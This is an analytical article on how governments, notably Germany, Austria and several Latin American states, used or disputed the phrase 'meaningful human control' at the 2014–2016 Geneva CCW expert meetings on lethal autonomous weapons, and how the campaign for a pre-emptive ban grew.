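# State positions on "meaningful human control" at the Geneva expert meetings on autonomous weapons, 2014–2016

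## The treaty, the phrase and the three meetings

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments met three times in Geneva between May 2014 and April 2016 to discuss them. The meetings were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The delegations never agreed on a definition of LAWS. Much of their discussion concerned "meaningful human control", a phrase from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO). The phrase expressed a demand that a human keep more than nominal control over the use of force. Most delegations used the phrase, reworded it or disputed it. A government that spoke only of "human control" had not necessarily accepted the longer phrase or the legal duty that Article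 36 attached to it.

### A treaty that works by consensus

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text sets the general rules, while separate protocols prohibit particular weapons, and the parties can add protocols as new weapons appear. In April 2015 it had five protocols and 120 parties, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015). Campaigners cared most about the fourth protocol, on blinding laser weapons (1995), because it gave them a precedent for a pre-emptive ban, a treaty prohibition that states adopt before a weapon exists.

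The parties decide by consensus, so one objecting state can stop a mandate, a recommendation or a new protocol. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, describes this as a tradition more than a rule. Delegates adopted the convention without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. Later conferences followed the precedent, even though the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that they could choose another procedure. As of 2006, the parties had never taken a decision by vote, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 1st Meeting* (2007). Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had to negotiate treaties outside the CCW. In the LAWS discussions, dozens of states could therefore support a phrase and still fail to get it into an agreed text.

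All three Geneva meetings were informal meetings of experts, at which invited specialists gave talks and delegations responded and set out their views but did not negotiate treaty text. After each meeting, the chair wrote a report on his or her own responsibility. The states present did not adopt the report, so it does not commit any government.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW's formal working body. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an NGO coalition that Article 36 had helped to found and that wanted a ban on LAWS. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, called such groups the CCW's established method of work over two decades and argued that one on LAWS would show that the talks were meant to produce a result. Earlier groups had led to binding protocols, as the campaigners pointed out in Article 36's *States to start formal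 talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016). But the group that met in 2006 reached no consensus on mines other than anti-personnel mines, one of its main subjects. States created a GGE on LAWS only in December 2016. It adopted its report on 2024 to 2026 by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026).

### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

Governments first debated the subject on 30 May 2013, in the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" and called for a moratorium. Heyns said humans should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war", according to an AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013). Twenty states replied. Those that wanted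 the CCW to take up the matter included Brazil, France, Pakistan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States (Wareham, 2014, *Report on Activities*).

The change of forum mattered because the CCW deals with weapons of war, while Heyns had also raised the protection of life in peacetime. Austria and Brazil accepted the CCW but insisted that its work should not shut out other UN bodies such as the Human Rights Council.

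Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, who chaired the CCW's annual meeting, put forward a draft mandate on 11 November 2013. Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, describes the negotiations. India asked for and got a reference to the convention's objectives and purposes. Cuba wanted to delete the words "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing" technologies, also without success. Neither Cuba nor China blocked the text, though either could have, and the meeting adopted it on 15 November.

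According to *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the mandate provided for four days of talks on questions about "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS. Simon-Michel, the chair, was to report on the talks to the CCW's next annual meeting, in November 2014. The mandate's wording pointed the discussion towards future weapons, but Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pressed governments to begin with weapons already in service.

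### The legal terms behind the debate

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions. According to Boulanin and Grip in *Humanitarian arms control*, participants in 2014 agreed that LAWS would have to comply with IHL. They disagreed over whether the weapons could comply and whether IHL in its present form was enough.

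One existing safeguard is the weapons review, a state's legal check of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires it, and the NGO Article 36 is named after that provision. Several governments argued that thorough reviews could deal with LAWS. Their opponents often appealed to the Martens Clause of 1899, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no treaty applies. The clause gave critics of LAWS a way to bring moral objections into a legal argument.

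The ICRC supplied the term "critical functions", meaning selecting a target and attacking it. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to the first meeting, called the possible absence of human control over these functions the central issue. It also noted that some weapons with autonomy in these functions were already in use, under tight limits on their tasks, targets and surroundings. The ICRC was cautious about the new phrase. It saw general recognition that humans must keep some control, but asked what "meaningful human control" was, how states would put it into practice, and whether the required level was the same in all circumstances.

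### What Article 36 asked states to accept

Article 36 coined the phrase in a longer form, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (November 2013) put the idea to CCW delegates mainly as a question, inviting them to consider what such control would consist of. Six months later, Article 36 (2014) urged states, as a "first principle", to make meaningful human control over individual attacks an explicit legal requirement, and to support a prohibition on weapons that operate without it. It also asked governments to explain how they controlled the weapons they already had. Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, told the first meeting that the eventual aim was a new treaty in which a positive duty of control would itself rule out uncontrolled weapons.

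Most of the legal argument rested on the words "individual attacks". IHL places duties on people rather than machines. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, which include verifying the target, weighing the expected civilian harm and calling the attack off if circumstances change. The NGO Article 36 concluded that a machine may not move from one attack to the next unless a human makes a fresh legal judgment each time. Programming the judgment in beforehand would not be enough, because the law requires an assessment of a specific target in the circumstances of the moment.

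Article 36 did not demand a human decision for every shot, and accepted that one attack may involve several strikes on several objects. Its favourite example was the sensor-fused munition, which was already in service. This weapon searches an area that a commander has chosen and strikes the first object that matches a programmed profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. Because the commander does not pick the vehicle, control lies in the choice of profile and in the limits on area and time. If the area is small and the time is short, the commander can know what else the weapon might hit. Even so, a tractor, a lorry or a school bus could fit the heat profile, and Article 36 complained that neither manufacturers nor the states fielding these weapons had published which civilian objects might match.

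Military discussions often describe human oversight by a person's place in a "loop". A weapon with a person "in the loop" needs approval to attack, while one with a person "on the loop" attacks unless someone stops it. Article 36 did not accept either arrangement as sufficient. It gave the example of an operator who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This operator takes part in every attack but has no grounds to refuse one. On this view, the person needs enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects to predict what will happen and judge whether it is lawful.

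By the third meeting the organisation had worked this out in more detail. Richard Moyes, its managing partner, was due to address delegates on 12 April 2016, and the background paper for the talk, Article 36 (2016), sets out four elements of control:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that its users can understand how it works and how it is likely to respond.
- The user should have accurate information about the outcome the commander wants, about the weapon (including which objects it will treat as targets) and about the place of use, including any civilians there.
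- A human should judge and act in good time, because information about a place goes out of date. A weapon that runs for a long period may also need a means of stopping it.
- There should be accountability, both for the commander of the attack and for the wider system that produces and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

In this account, control is a matter of degree. In equally complex surroundings, people have less control over a weapon that operates across a larger area or for a longer time, though a wide stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. Article 36 set no thresholds and acknowledged that its elements did not by themselves show how much control was enough.

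That meant the phrase could be criticised as vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states defined the control they had in mind, and that "meaningful" was meant to start negotiations on that definition. Its own 2014 paper had allowed "sufficient or appropriate" as alternatives. The reply works well enough against those who prefer another adjective, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know, before it accepts a legal duty, which of its current weapons would breach that duty.

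Article 36 also argued that a new rule would not be redundant even if IHL already requires human judgment over each attack, because the law does not fix how large "an attack" may be. A commander might reasonably treat a group of armoured vehicles in a known, bounded area as the object of one attack. As the same vehicles spread over a much wider area and the commander knows less about it, the legal assessment at some point becomes unreasonable, but the law does not specify that point. Article 36 feared that autonomous weapons would stretch the concept of an attack until one human decision covered a whole operation. It thought weapons reviews were a weak defence against this, because reviewers would be applying legal tests that the use of the weapon was helping to loosen. This is a prediction about how armed forces would come to interpret the law, and a state that trusted its own lawyers could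 reject it and still accept that humans must make the legal judgments.

### The meetings and their records

Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, gives attendance figures for all three meetings.

| Dates | Chair | States attending |
|---|---|---|
| 13–16 May 2014 | Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel (France) | 87 |
| 13–17 April 2015 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 90 |
| 11–15 April 2016 | Michael Biontino (Germany) | 94 |

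Other counts differ slightly. Wareham's report on the 2014 meeting gives both 87 and 86, and Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, counted 88 states in April 2015. The difference in mandates was more important. The 2014 and 2015 mandates provided for discussion and a chair's report. The 2016 mandate, which UNODA reproduces, also allowed the meeting to agree recommendations by consensus, so delegations that year had a common text to negotiate.

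The chairs' reports cover the whole of each meeting, but each is one diplomat's summary. The UN and Reaching Critical Will (the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom) put many governments' written statements online. A UN sound recording of at least one 2016 session also survives, with time marks for each speaker. The written statements and recordings are the best evidence of a state's exact words.

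Much of the rest comes from the campaign's own reports. Wareham compiled them from the online statements and from notes by staff of Human Rights Watch and Reaching Critical Will and by Harvard Law School students. The reports are detailed and include remarks from question sessions, for which few governments had a prepared text, but the people who produced them had a stake in the outcome. In the 2015 report, Wareham wrote that the phrase "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban". Several governments that used the phrase did not accept that it meant this.

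The reports do not always distinguish the full phrase from looser wording. The overview in the 2014 report lists Austria and Germany among the states that stressed "meaningful human control", but the report's account of the opening debate says they spoke of "human control". Both descriptions may be right, for different sessions, but only the statements can confirm this, and some are missing. UNODA's index lists no text from Brazil, Canada, China, Mexico or Palestine for the opening debate of 2015.

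## Germany and Austria: human control as a requirement of law and ethics

Germany and Austria both told the first Geneva meeting, in May 2014, that humans must keep control over decisions to kill. Germany later ruled out acquiring lethal autonomous weapons systems and proposed that governments publish how they review new weapons. Austria held that weapons without meaningful human control already violated international humanitarian law, and it asked states to freeze programmes that might produce them.

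### Germany: from "human control" to the full phrase

Germany's opening statement referred to "human control" rather than "meaningful human control", saying it was "indispensable to maintain human control over the decision to kill another human being" (quoted in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, 2016, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, IHRC). Germany made a legal argument as well as this moral one. According to Wareham, it called human control a foundation of IHL, appealed to the rights to life and dignity, and said "we cannot take humans out of the loop". It did not intend to have weapons that took life-and-death decisions away from human control, and it wanted other states to share that understanding.

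On the second day, in the session on ethics, Germany observed that new technologies change what people find acceptable, and that weapons once thought unacceptable had become normal. It did not want society to grow used to machines making life-and-death decisions before anyone had thought the ethics through. It then asked what "meaningful human control" was.

Germany partly answered this in the legal session that afternoon, saying that the concept might not be a legal principle but could guide states' thinking. It also disagreed with the invited lawyers, who had argued that LAWS were not inherently illegal. Germany thought it "incontrovertible" that IHL applied to LAWS. But a weapon that passes a legal review may still be unlawful under IHL to use in a particular attack.

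Germany used a different term earlier in the 2014 meeting, but by the closing session on 16 May it had adopted the full phrase "meaningful human control". It stressed such control over the decision of life and death and was pleased to find the view "widely shared".

*Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, by the NGO Article 36, lists Germany and Austria among five states that made strong statements about human control "over individual attacks". But neither delegation mentions individual attacks in Wareham's summaries. Germany spoke of the decision over life and death, which could refer to a single attack or a whole operation.

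Germany took a firmer position in April 2015. In the legal session, it addressed whether future LAWS could function in accordance with IHL and said that "the technical capability will not be possible". Two days later, in the closing exchange, it refused to accept that a life-and-death decision might be taken "solely by an autonomous system without any possibility for a human intervention". It added, "The development or acquisition of LAWS is therefore excluded." Few governments had applied a stated principle so directly to their own procurement.

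Read literally, though, the refusal covers less than the phrase Germany had endorsed a year earlier. A person "on the loop" can intervene even while knowing little about the target, so the German sentence does not clearly exclude a weapon supervised in this way. Germany may well have intended a stricter test, since it had called for meaningful control in 2014, but its 2015 wording did not make that clear. The refusal also required little of Germany at the time, because Germany itself counted it as common ground that LAWS did not exist and that no state seemed to be developing them.

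Germany wanted openness from other states. Wareham records that it suggested the CCW could provide a framework for making national weapons review procedures public, and said it was ready to support "the development of a consensus among States for a transparency instrument". It called this a "first step". Germany also favoured a Group of Governmental Experts, but with the modest task of meeting "to discuss and propose transparency measures".

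The proposal had the advantage that parties to Additional Protocol I already had to review new weapons. Publishing the review procedures would not oblige any state to give up a weapon. Sweden offered to help develop ways of sharing information, and Ian Anthony of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested collecting it at a central point.

Sarah Knuckey, an invited speaker who favoured transparency, said it could not by itself answer the ethical and legal questions. Several delegations thought it premature to demand openness about weapons that nobody had defined, and India warned that debating only transparency would legitimise their production. The ICRC objected that encouraging national reviews could not replace a discussion of international limits. Germany's plan would have shown how each state judged its own weapons but let each apply its own standard of human control.

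Germany kept using the full phrase "meaningful human control" after the second meeting. At the CCW's annual meeting in November 2015, it was among the states that described such control over all weapons and over life-and-death decisions as fundamentally necessary, according to Reaching Critical Will. The same group's *Statements from the 2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* shows that Germany and Austria both spoke again on 11 April 2016, the first day of the third meeting. It has a separate entry for the German ambassador, Michael Biontino, who spoke as chair and not for his government.

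### Austria: unlawful weapons and a freeze

Austria was cautious at first. According to Wareham's summary of its opening statement in May 2014, Austria said that states could not ignore a development that was revolutionising warfare "before our eyes", and that LAWS would operate with less human control than traditional weapons, or with none. It thought it premature to look for common definitions. It reported "serious doubts" among lawyers and roboticists that LAWS "can ever comply" with the laws of war, and asked who would be responsible for violations. It also wanted governments to consider the philosophical side of the subject and encouraged NGOs to stimulate public debate.

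Three days later Austria spoke first in the closing session and went much further. Its main conclusion was that "not everything that is technically possible should be developed", because law and ethics set boundaries. It said that weapons without meaningful human control violate IHL, and that several other delegations had taken the same position. It also said that states should freeze their current programmes and start no new ones.

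The claim about IHL comes from the campaign's paraphrase, so its exact legal wording is uncertain. The claim about other delegations also needs qualifying. Croatia did say that taking life-and-death decisions away from human control would be contrary to IHL. Germany had called human control a foundation of IHL, but had also doubted whether "meaningful human control" was a legal principle. Many governments wanted meaningful human control without saying that existing law required it.

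A freeze also differs from a ban, because it would have stopped development while states worked out rules and could have ended once they agreed on them. Austria was not among the five states that Wareham counted as explicitly calling for a ban during the 2014 meeting. Neither Austria nor Germany is among the nine that Human Rights Watch and IHRC list as having done so by November 2015.

Before the second meeting, Biontino invited governments to submit their views in writing, and Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan did so. Austria submitted a working paper entitled *The concept of "meaningful human control"*. It is the only one of the five submissions with the phrase in its title, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting*. Chile wrote about human rights and ethics, while Japan and Cuba submitted general statements of their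 positions. Austria thus singled out the concept itself as a subject for governments to work on.

On the last day of the meeting, Austria urged delegations to set up a Group of Governmental Experts because this "provides a more authoritative basis for the work" (quoted by Wareham). It also asked them to examine the legal questions thoroughly, and named weapons reviews, the Martens Clause and the concept of meaningful human control.

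Those subjects are connected. Before approving a weapon, a reviewer has to know what the law requires of it and, if the law requires human control, how much is enough. If no specific rule answers that question, the Martens Clause is the obvious place to look. Austria's request for an examination was milder than its 2014 statement, which had presented the legal conclusion as already established. Austria may have become less certain, or it may have thought that a finding by a formal group would carry more weight than its own assertion.

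### Does existing law already require human control?

Campaigners gave the most detailed legal case for Austria's claim. Nash (2014), speaking for Article 36, reminded delegates in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that commanders must judge each attack themselves. Article 36's *Key issues for debate on autonomous weapons systems* accordingly describes human control over when, where and how weapons are used as "implicit in existing international law".

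Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that telling a civilian from a fighter often depends on tone of voice or body language, which humans can read because they can identify with other humans. Proportionality also depends on the particular case, and the legal test is what a reasonable commander would have done. If a weapon selects and attacks its targets without meaningful control, nobody makes these judgments about the actual target, so on this argument the attack is unlawful even if it happens to hit a soldier.

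This reasoning combines two independent claims. One is a prediction that machines will not be able to apply the rules. Germany's remark about technical capability and the "serious doubts" that Austria reported were both of this kind. Sweden was more reserved in 2014, saying that IHL effectively ruled out autonomous weapons at that stage but that technology might overcome the problem. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, told the same session that computers might one day distinguish civilians from combatants as well as human soldiers do. If machines became able to apply the rules, a legal objection based on this prediction would no longer hold.

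The other claim is that the law reserves the judgment to humans no matter how good machines become. Austria's closing statement depends on this claim, because it was about weapons without meaningful control in general. Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School rejected the claim, denying that compliance with IHL depended on anything inherent in human judgment. He also pointed out that a requirement of meaningful human control could cast doubt on many weapons already in use. Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy thought existing law "adequate" and proposed both guidance on weapons reviews and a search for agreement on ethical limits. In 2015 two more invited lawyers, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, took much the same view and argued against both a ban and a moratorium.

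Their case is most persuasive when they accept that humans must make the legal judgment and dispute only the timing. Suppose a commander sends a predictable weapon for a short time into an area known to be free of civilians. A human has judged the attack, and the weapon then finds the individual targets. IHL does not specify how much time may pass between the judgment and the strike, or how closely the commander must have identified each target. Thilo Marauhn of the University of Giessen argued similarly that the decisive moment for responsibility is "the launching of the attack", so that neither the programmer nor the commander would escape the law. If this is right, IHL forbids many uses of autonomous weapons but permits others, whereas Austria had suggested that it outlaws the whole class.

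The argument depends heavily on predictability. Sassòli called predictability imperative, and the ICRC asked how anyone could test and verify a weapon whose likely effects were unpredictable. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics within the campaign, objected to Marauhn's focus on the moment of launch, arguing that if the machine takes the final decision, the launch only begins a gradual release of control. This objection is strongest for a weapon that roams widely for hours. It is much weaker for a short attack on a known and empty area, where the legal position of those who thought IHL sufficient is stronger.

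In April 2015, Greece asked what legal basis a prohibition on LAWS would have if the weapons could comply fully with IHL. It was uncomfortable with leaving life-and-death decisions to machines, but the only legal principle that came to mind was the Martens Clause, and it said it had "doubts" that so general a principle could lead to a new set of binding rules. Melzer and Waxman had already argued that the clause imposed no separate obligation. The ICRC replied that the clause was part of customary law and that the International Court of Justice had called it an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in technology.

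Human Rights Watch and IHRC relied on the Martens Clause for the principle of humanity, which they connect with compassion, a feeling that machines cannot have. But the clause is meant for cases that no treaty covers, so anyone who invokes it accepts that the specific rules may not settle the question. This is in tension with a claim that they already do.

The memorandum by Human Rights Watch and IHRC also cites the law of responsibility in support of its position. A commander is liable for the crimes of subordinates only if he or she had effective control over them, meaning the ability to prevent or punish those crimes. A similar test determines whether a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had not controlled the Nicaraguan contras closely enough to be responsible for their violations, although it had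 financed, trained and equipped them. In 2007 the court specified that the state's control must extend to the particular operation in which the violations occurred.

The parallel with "individual attacks" is a good one, but these rules determine who is to blame after a crime and do not forbid anyone to act without control. The memorandum treats them as models for a future rule.

Its examples from arms treaties support the same conclusion. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibited unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outlawed anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. In both cases, governments treated the loss of control as a reason for prohibition.

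Biological and chemical weapons offer a more helpful precedent for Austria, which shows that states can hold that a practice is already unlawful and still want a treaty against it. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared the use of these weapons contrary to general principles of international law, partly because their effects were "often uncontrollable and unpredictable". Eighty states voted in favour, three voted against, and 36 abstained. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972.

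In 2014, Article 36 thought that the principles of humanity could be understood to require moral reasoning by a human over each attack, but it still wanted a new instrument to make this explicit. The instrument would also add to existing law. Under the rule that Human Rights Watch and IHRC proposed, a commander could face prosecution for using a weapon without meaningful control even if the attack harmed no civilians. They also wanted to prohibit development and production, whereas the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution concern the conduct of attacks.

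Human Rights Watch (2014) replied to those who thought IHL sufficient that the CCW would be unnecessary if existing law could deal with every problematic weapon. This is a fair answer to anyone who opposes new weapons treaties on principle. It does not show that autonomous weapons need a treaty, because the parties to the CCW have never prohibited every new weapon, and Waxman and Melzer were arguing about autonomous weapons specifically.

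On balance, IHL as it stood in 2014 supported much of the demand for meaningful human control. It required human judgment about attacks and did not allow a machine to bear legal responsibility. But it did not specify the minimum information, the maximum delay or the size of an attack, which determine whether control is "meaningful" in Article 36's sense. Germany's description of the phrase as a guide fitted the law better than Austria's claim that every weapon without such control violated it.

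### Why the two states wanted different things

The legal difference partly explains the difference in policy. A government that believes a weapon would be unlawful has good reason to ask everyone to stop developing it, as Austria did. Germany saw "meaningful human control" as a guide, so it could adopt it for its own forces and ask others to explain their own guides.

The two governments also seem to have disagreed about the urgency. Austria spoke of a revolution already under way and of "current programmes". Germany said in 2015 that nobody appeared to be developing LAWS, and it doubted that such weapons could ever meet the legal standard. On that view, a freeze would have had little to stop, while an exchange of information would at least show whether anyone was developing them.

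The CCW's consensus rule may also help explain the gap. Germany wanted an instrument that all parties could accept, and openness about reviews was a smaller demand on military powers than a halt to research. Austria was less attached to the CCW and had said from the start that it also favoured discussion in other forums. These explanations are inferences from what the delegations said, and the gap should not be overstated. Both governments wanted a formal expert group, and neither had yet joined the call for a ban. But Germany wanted the group to work on transparency, while Austria wanted it to work on the law.

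German policy remained unclear after 2016. In September 2018, the foreign minister urged states at the UN "to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!" (Human Rights Watch, 2019), yet Germany and France were proposing a non-binding declaration instead of a ban treaty. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), still had to urge the government to say how it understood "human control". The governing parties' coalition agreement rejected autonomous weapons "beyond the control of humans", but the core issues remained in dispute, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020).

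In its later statements Germany has attached less importance to the word "meaningful". Germany (2024) told the CCW's annual meeting that states should develop, deploy and use weapons only "within a framework of human control", and saw broad agreement on the substance whatever words each country preferred. Germany (2025) said that military AI in general offers its armed forces opportunities that call for "careful consideration of risks and benefits". Austria has kept the original phrase. Its later *Revised working paper* proposes international prohibitions and positive obligations, with regular review, to ensure that "meaningful human control is preserved over the use of force".

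## Latin American states: from human control to a ban

Unlike Germany and Austria, several Latin American governments called for a ban during the Geneva meetings. Cuba and Ecuador did so in May 2014. By April 2016, seven of the fourteen states that supported a ban were Latin American, including Mexico and Chile, which had earlier asked for human control. Argentina, Brazil and Colombia did not call for a ban in these years. They treated human control as a standard that governments still had to work out, whereas supporters of a ban saw the lack of it as a reason to prohibit the weapons.

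In May 2013, before the CCW took up autonomous weapons, Argentina delivered a joint statement for the 33 members of the Latin American and Caribbean Group during a Human Rights Council debate. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch's survey of national positions, reports that the group warned the weapons could encourage reprisals, retaliation and terrorism. At the CCW meetings, the region's governments spoke individually, and their positions soon diverged.

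### Brazil, Argentina and Colombia: control as a standard

According to Wareham's paraphrase, Brazil told the first meeting that ethical and moral standards require "meaningful supervision" of any decision to take a life. Supervision may be less than control, since it could mean only the power to stop a weapon. Brazil did not say how much supervision it meant. It cited the Golem, the artificial servant of Jewish legend, to argue that technology is not always the best answer, especially in war.

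Brazil relied on the Martens Clause for its legal argument, calling it a "keystone" of IHL that "allows us to navigate safely in new and dangerous waters". On this reading, the clause protects people while governments are still deciding whether to write a specific rule, so it supports caution but gives a commander no standard for how much supervision is enough.

Brazil's ambassador, Pedro Motta Pinto Coelho, chaired the session on ethics. In his summary, he noted that letting machines decide to take a life can affect human dignity and therefore international law. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) later commended Brazil for this role and for supporting a Group of Governmental Experts.

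At the later meetings Brazil mostly asked questions, several of which exposed weaknesses in relying on national weapons reviews. In April 2015 it asked the invited lawyers whether, if a state had built an autonomous weapon, different countries would develop different benchmarks for proportionality and military advantage. In April 2016 it agreed with China's criticism that reviews were a form of unilateral self-discipline. It added that Additional Protocol I seemed to be written for human actions, so its relevance to machines was doubtful. These points favour an international standard, but according to Human Rights Watch, Brazil did not call for a ban until November 2017.

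In the closing session of May 2014, Argentina said that definitions and scope were difficult because LAWS did not exist, and that it was therefore of "paramount importance" to concentrate on the concept of "meaningful human control". Governments could say what they expected of the person using a weapon without being able to describe the weapon itself. Argentina accepted that IHL might apply to LAWS but saw "numerous issues of compliance" and wanted more openness, including about weapons reviews.

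Argentina said little at the third meeting until the last afternoon, when it warned that a "lack of human control can lead this weapon to be misused". Wareham's notes do not include the word "meaningful" in this statement. Argentina did not ask for a prohibition at the meeting, but it did in December 2016, eight months after the last informal meeting.

Colombia first spoke on the subject on 17 April 2015. It wanted multilateral regulation to ensure that "the control by humans persists at all times", so that no machine would make life-or-death decisions. It referred to human control without the qualifier "meaningful". The words "at all times" could be stricter than Article 36's demand, since they suggest continuous control while a weapon is running, not only a judgment about each attack. But Colombia did not say what form the control should take, and regulation can mean limits on use as well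 as a ban.

### Ecuador and Cuba: a ban from the first meeting

Ecuador opened the general debate on 13 May 2014. It said it was unacceptable to assign fundamental decisions about life and death to autonomous weapons, and asked who would be responsible for war crimes. It proposed a protocol prohibiting the design and use of these weapons, and called the protocol on blinding lasers an "excellent example". In April 2015 Wareham listed Ecuador both among the states urging a ban and among those interested in meaningful human control. The list of states interested in meaningful human control also included Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico, but not Cuba.

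On the last day of the first meeting, Cuba called for a legally binding framework to prohibit autonomous weapons before anyone used them. It thought the money spent on developing them should benefit humankind instead. Cuba repeated the demand at both later meetings and submitted a national position paper in 2015. In a statement on ethics that year, it defined LAWS as weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". It told the legal session that it was "completely unethical" to let a machine make life-and-death decisions.

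In April 2016 Cuba said that "oversight by a human controller" was essential for targeting and attack, and that a person must remain in the loop for both. It said that semi-autonomous systems needed separate analysis and deserved regulation, but "not necessarily prohibition". Cuba therefore called for human control as well as a ban, though Wareham's notes do not show it using the phrase "meaningful human control".

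### How Mexico and Chile changed their positions

Mexico made most of its case for a ban in May 2014, two years before it called for one. It said that LAWS "have the power to decide in an arbitrary fashion on life and death", and that there was "absolutely no doubt" that new technologies had to comply with the principle of humanity and the dictates of conscience. Two days later, in the legal session, it agreed that the weapons could not comply with key principles of IHL. It recognised the need for "a significant level of human control" in addition to weapons reviews.

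In an overview of that meeting, Wareham reports that Mexico stressed "meaningful human control", but in the session notes Mexico's wording is only "a significant level of human control" and, on the last day, "human control". "Significant" is not obviously weaker than "meaningful". However, Mexico had chosen its own adjective and did not attach a treaty proposal to it. On the last day, it asked for more discussion of human control, the definition of autonomy, the right to life and best practices in weapons reviews.

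By April 2015 Mexico was using the campaigners' vocabulary, urging further discussion of meaningful human control and of autonomy in critical functions. It repeated that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet the principles of IHL and human rights law, but still did not call for a ban.

On 13 April 2016, in the second legal session of the third meeting, Mexico announced that it favoured "the negotiation of a legally-binding instrument to preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons". It called such a ban preventive because the weapons did not yet exist, and added that the negotiations need not take place in the CCW.

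Mexico's view of the law had hardly changed, but its proposed remedy had. A state convinced that a weapon can never comply with IHL can reject it in its own legal review, but that review does not bind other states, whose lawyers may reach the opposite conclusion. A treaty would settle the matter for all its parties. Mexico also left open the possibility of using another forum, so its proposal did not depend on the consent of every party to the CCW.

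Chile's path was shorter. Wareham dates its first statement on the subject to 13 April 2015, but Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of States Parties* lists Chile as a speaker on LAWS in November 2014, and according to Wareham's own notes, it joined a technical discussion in May 2014.

Chile submitted a paper on LAWS, human rights and ethics before the second meeting and raised the same themes in the debate. It found it "unacceptable for a machine to decide who lives and who dies", and proposed that the CCW adopt a further protocol on these weapons. This was a proposal for new law but not necessarily for a ban, because a protocol can either restrict how armed forces use a weapon, as the one on incendiary weapons does, or outlaw it altogether.

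On 14 April 2016, Chile spoke of the risks created by a lack of human control and endorsed a pre-emptive ban. Its representative told the campaign to "put us on the list". According to Human Rights Watch, Chile argued that existing international law was insufficient and cited the precedent of blinding lasers. Chile still called for human control in August 2018, when it joined Austria and Brazil in proposing negotiations on a binding instrument "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons.

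The new mandate may help explain the timing of both changes. Governments had to agree on recommendations for the CCW's review conference that December, which gave them a reason to declare what they wanted the talks to produce. Neither Mexico nor Chile gave this as its motive, but Algeria, Costa Rica and Nicaragua declared support for a ban at the same meeting.

### From five states to fourteen

The campaign kept the list of states calling for a ban. Wareham names the fourteen on it as of April 2016, and her reports on the three meetings show when they joined.

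| When they joined | States | Total |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Holy See, Pakistan | 5 |
| April 2015 | Bolivia, Ghana, Palestine | 8 |
| Between the second and third meetings | Zimbabwe | 9 |
| April 2016 | Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nicaragua | 14 |

Bolivia spoke on the last day of the 2015 meeting, after the chair had presented his draft report, and is the last state recorded in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts*. It held that nobody should delegate the right to life, and doubted that IHL and human rights law were sufficient. By 2020, according to Human Rights Watch, this was its only public comment on the subject, and it had attended no other CCW meeting on LAWS.

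Costa Rica warned the UN General Assembly in October 2013 that growing autonomy would worsen many of the problems with armed drones. On 11 April 2016 it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons "before they are built", as they had done with blinding lasers.

The evidence for Nicaragua is much thinner. In her overview, Wareham says that Nicaragua called for a ban at the third meeting, but she records no intervention by it in any session. Reaching Critical Will does not list it among the opening speakers either. Nicaragua may have stated its position in some other way, but its wording is unknown, as is whether it connected a ban to human control.

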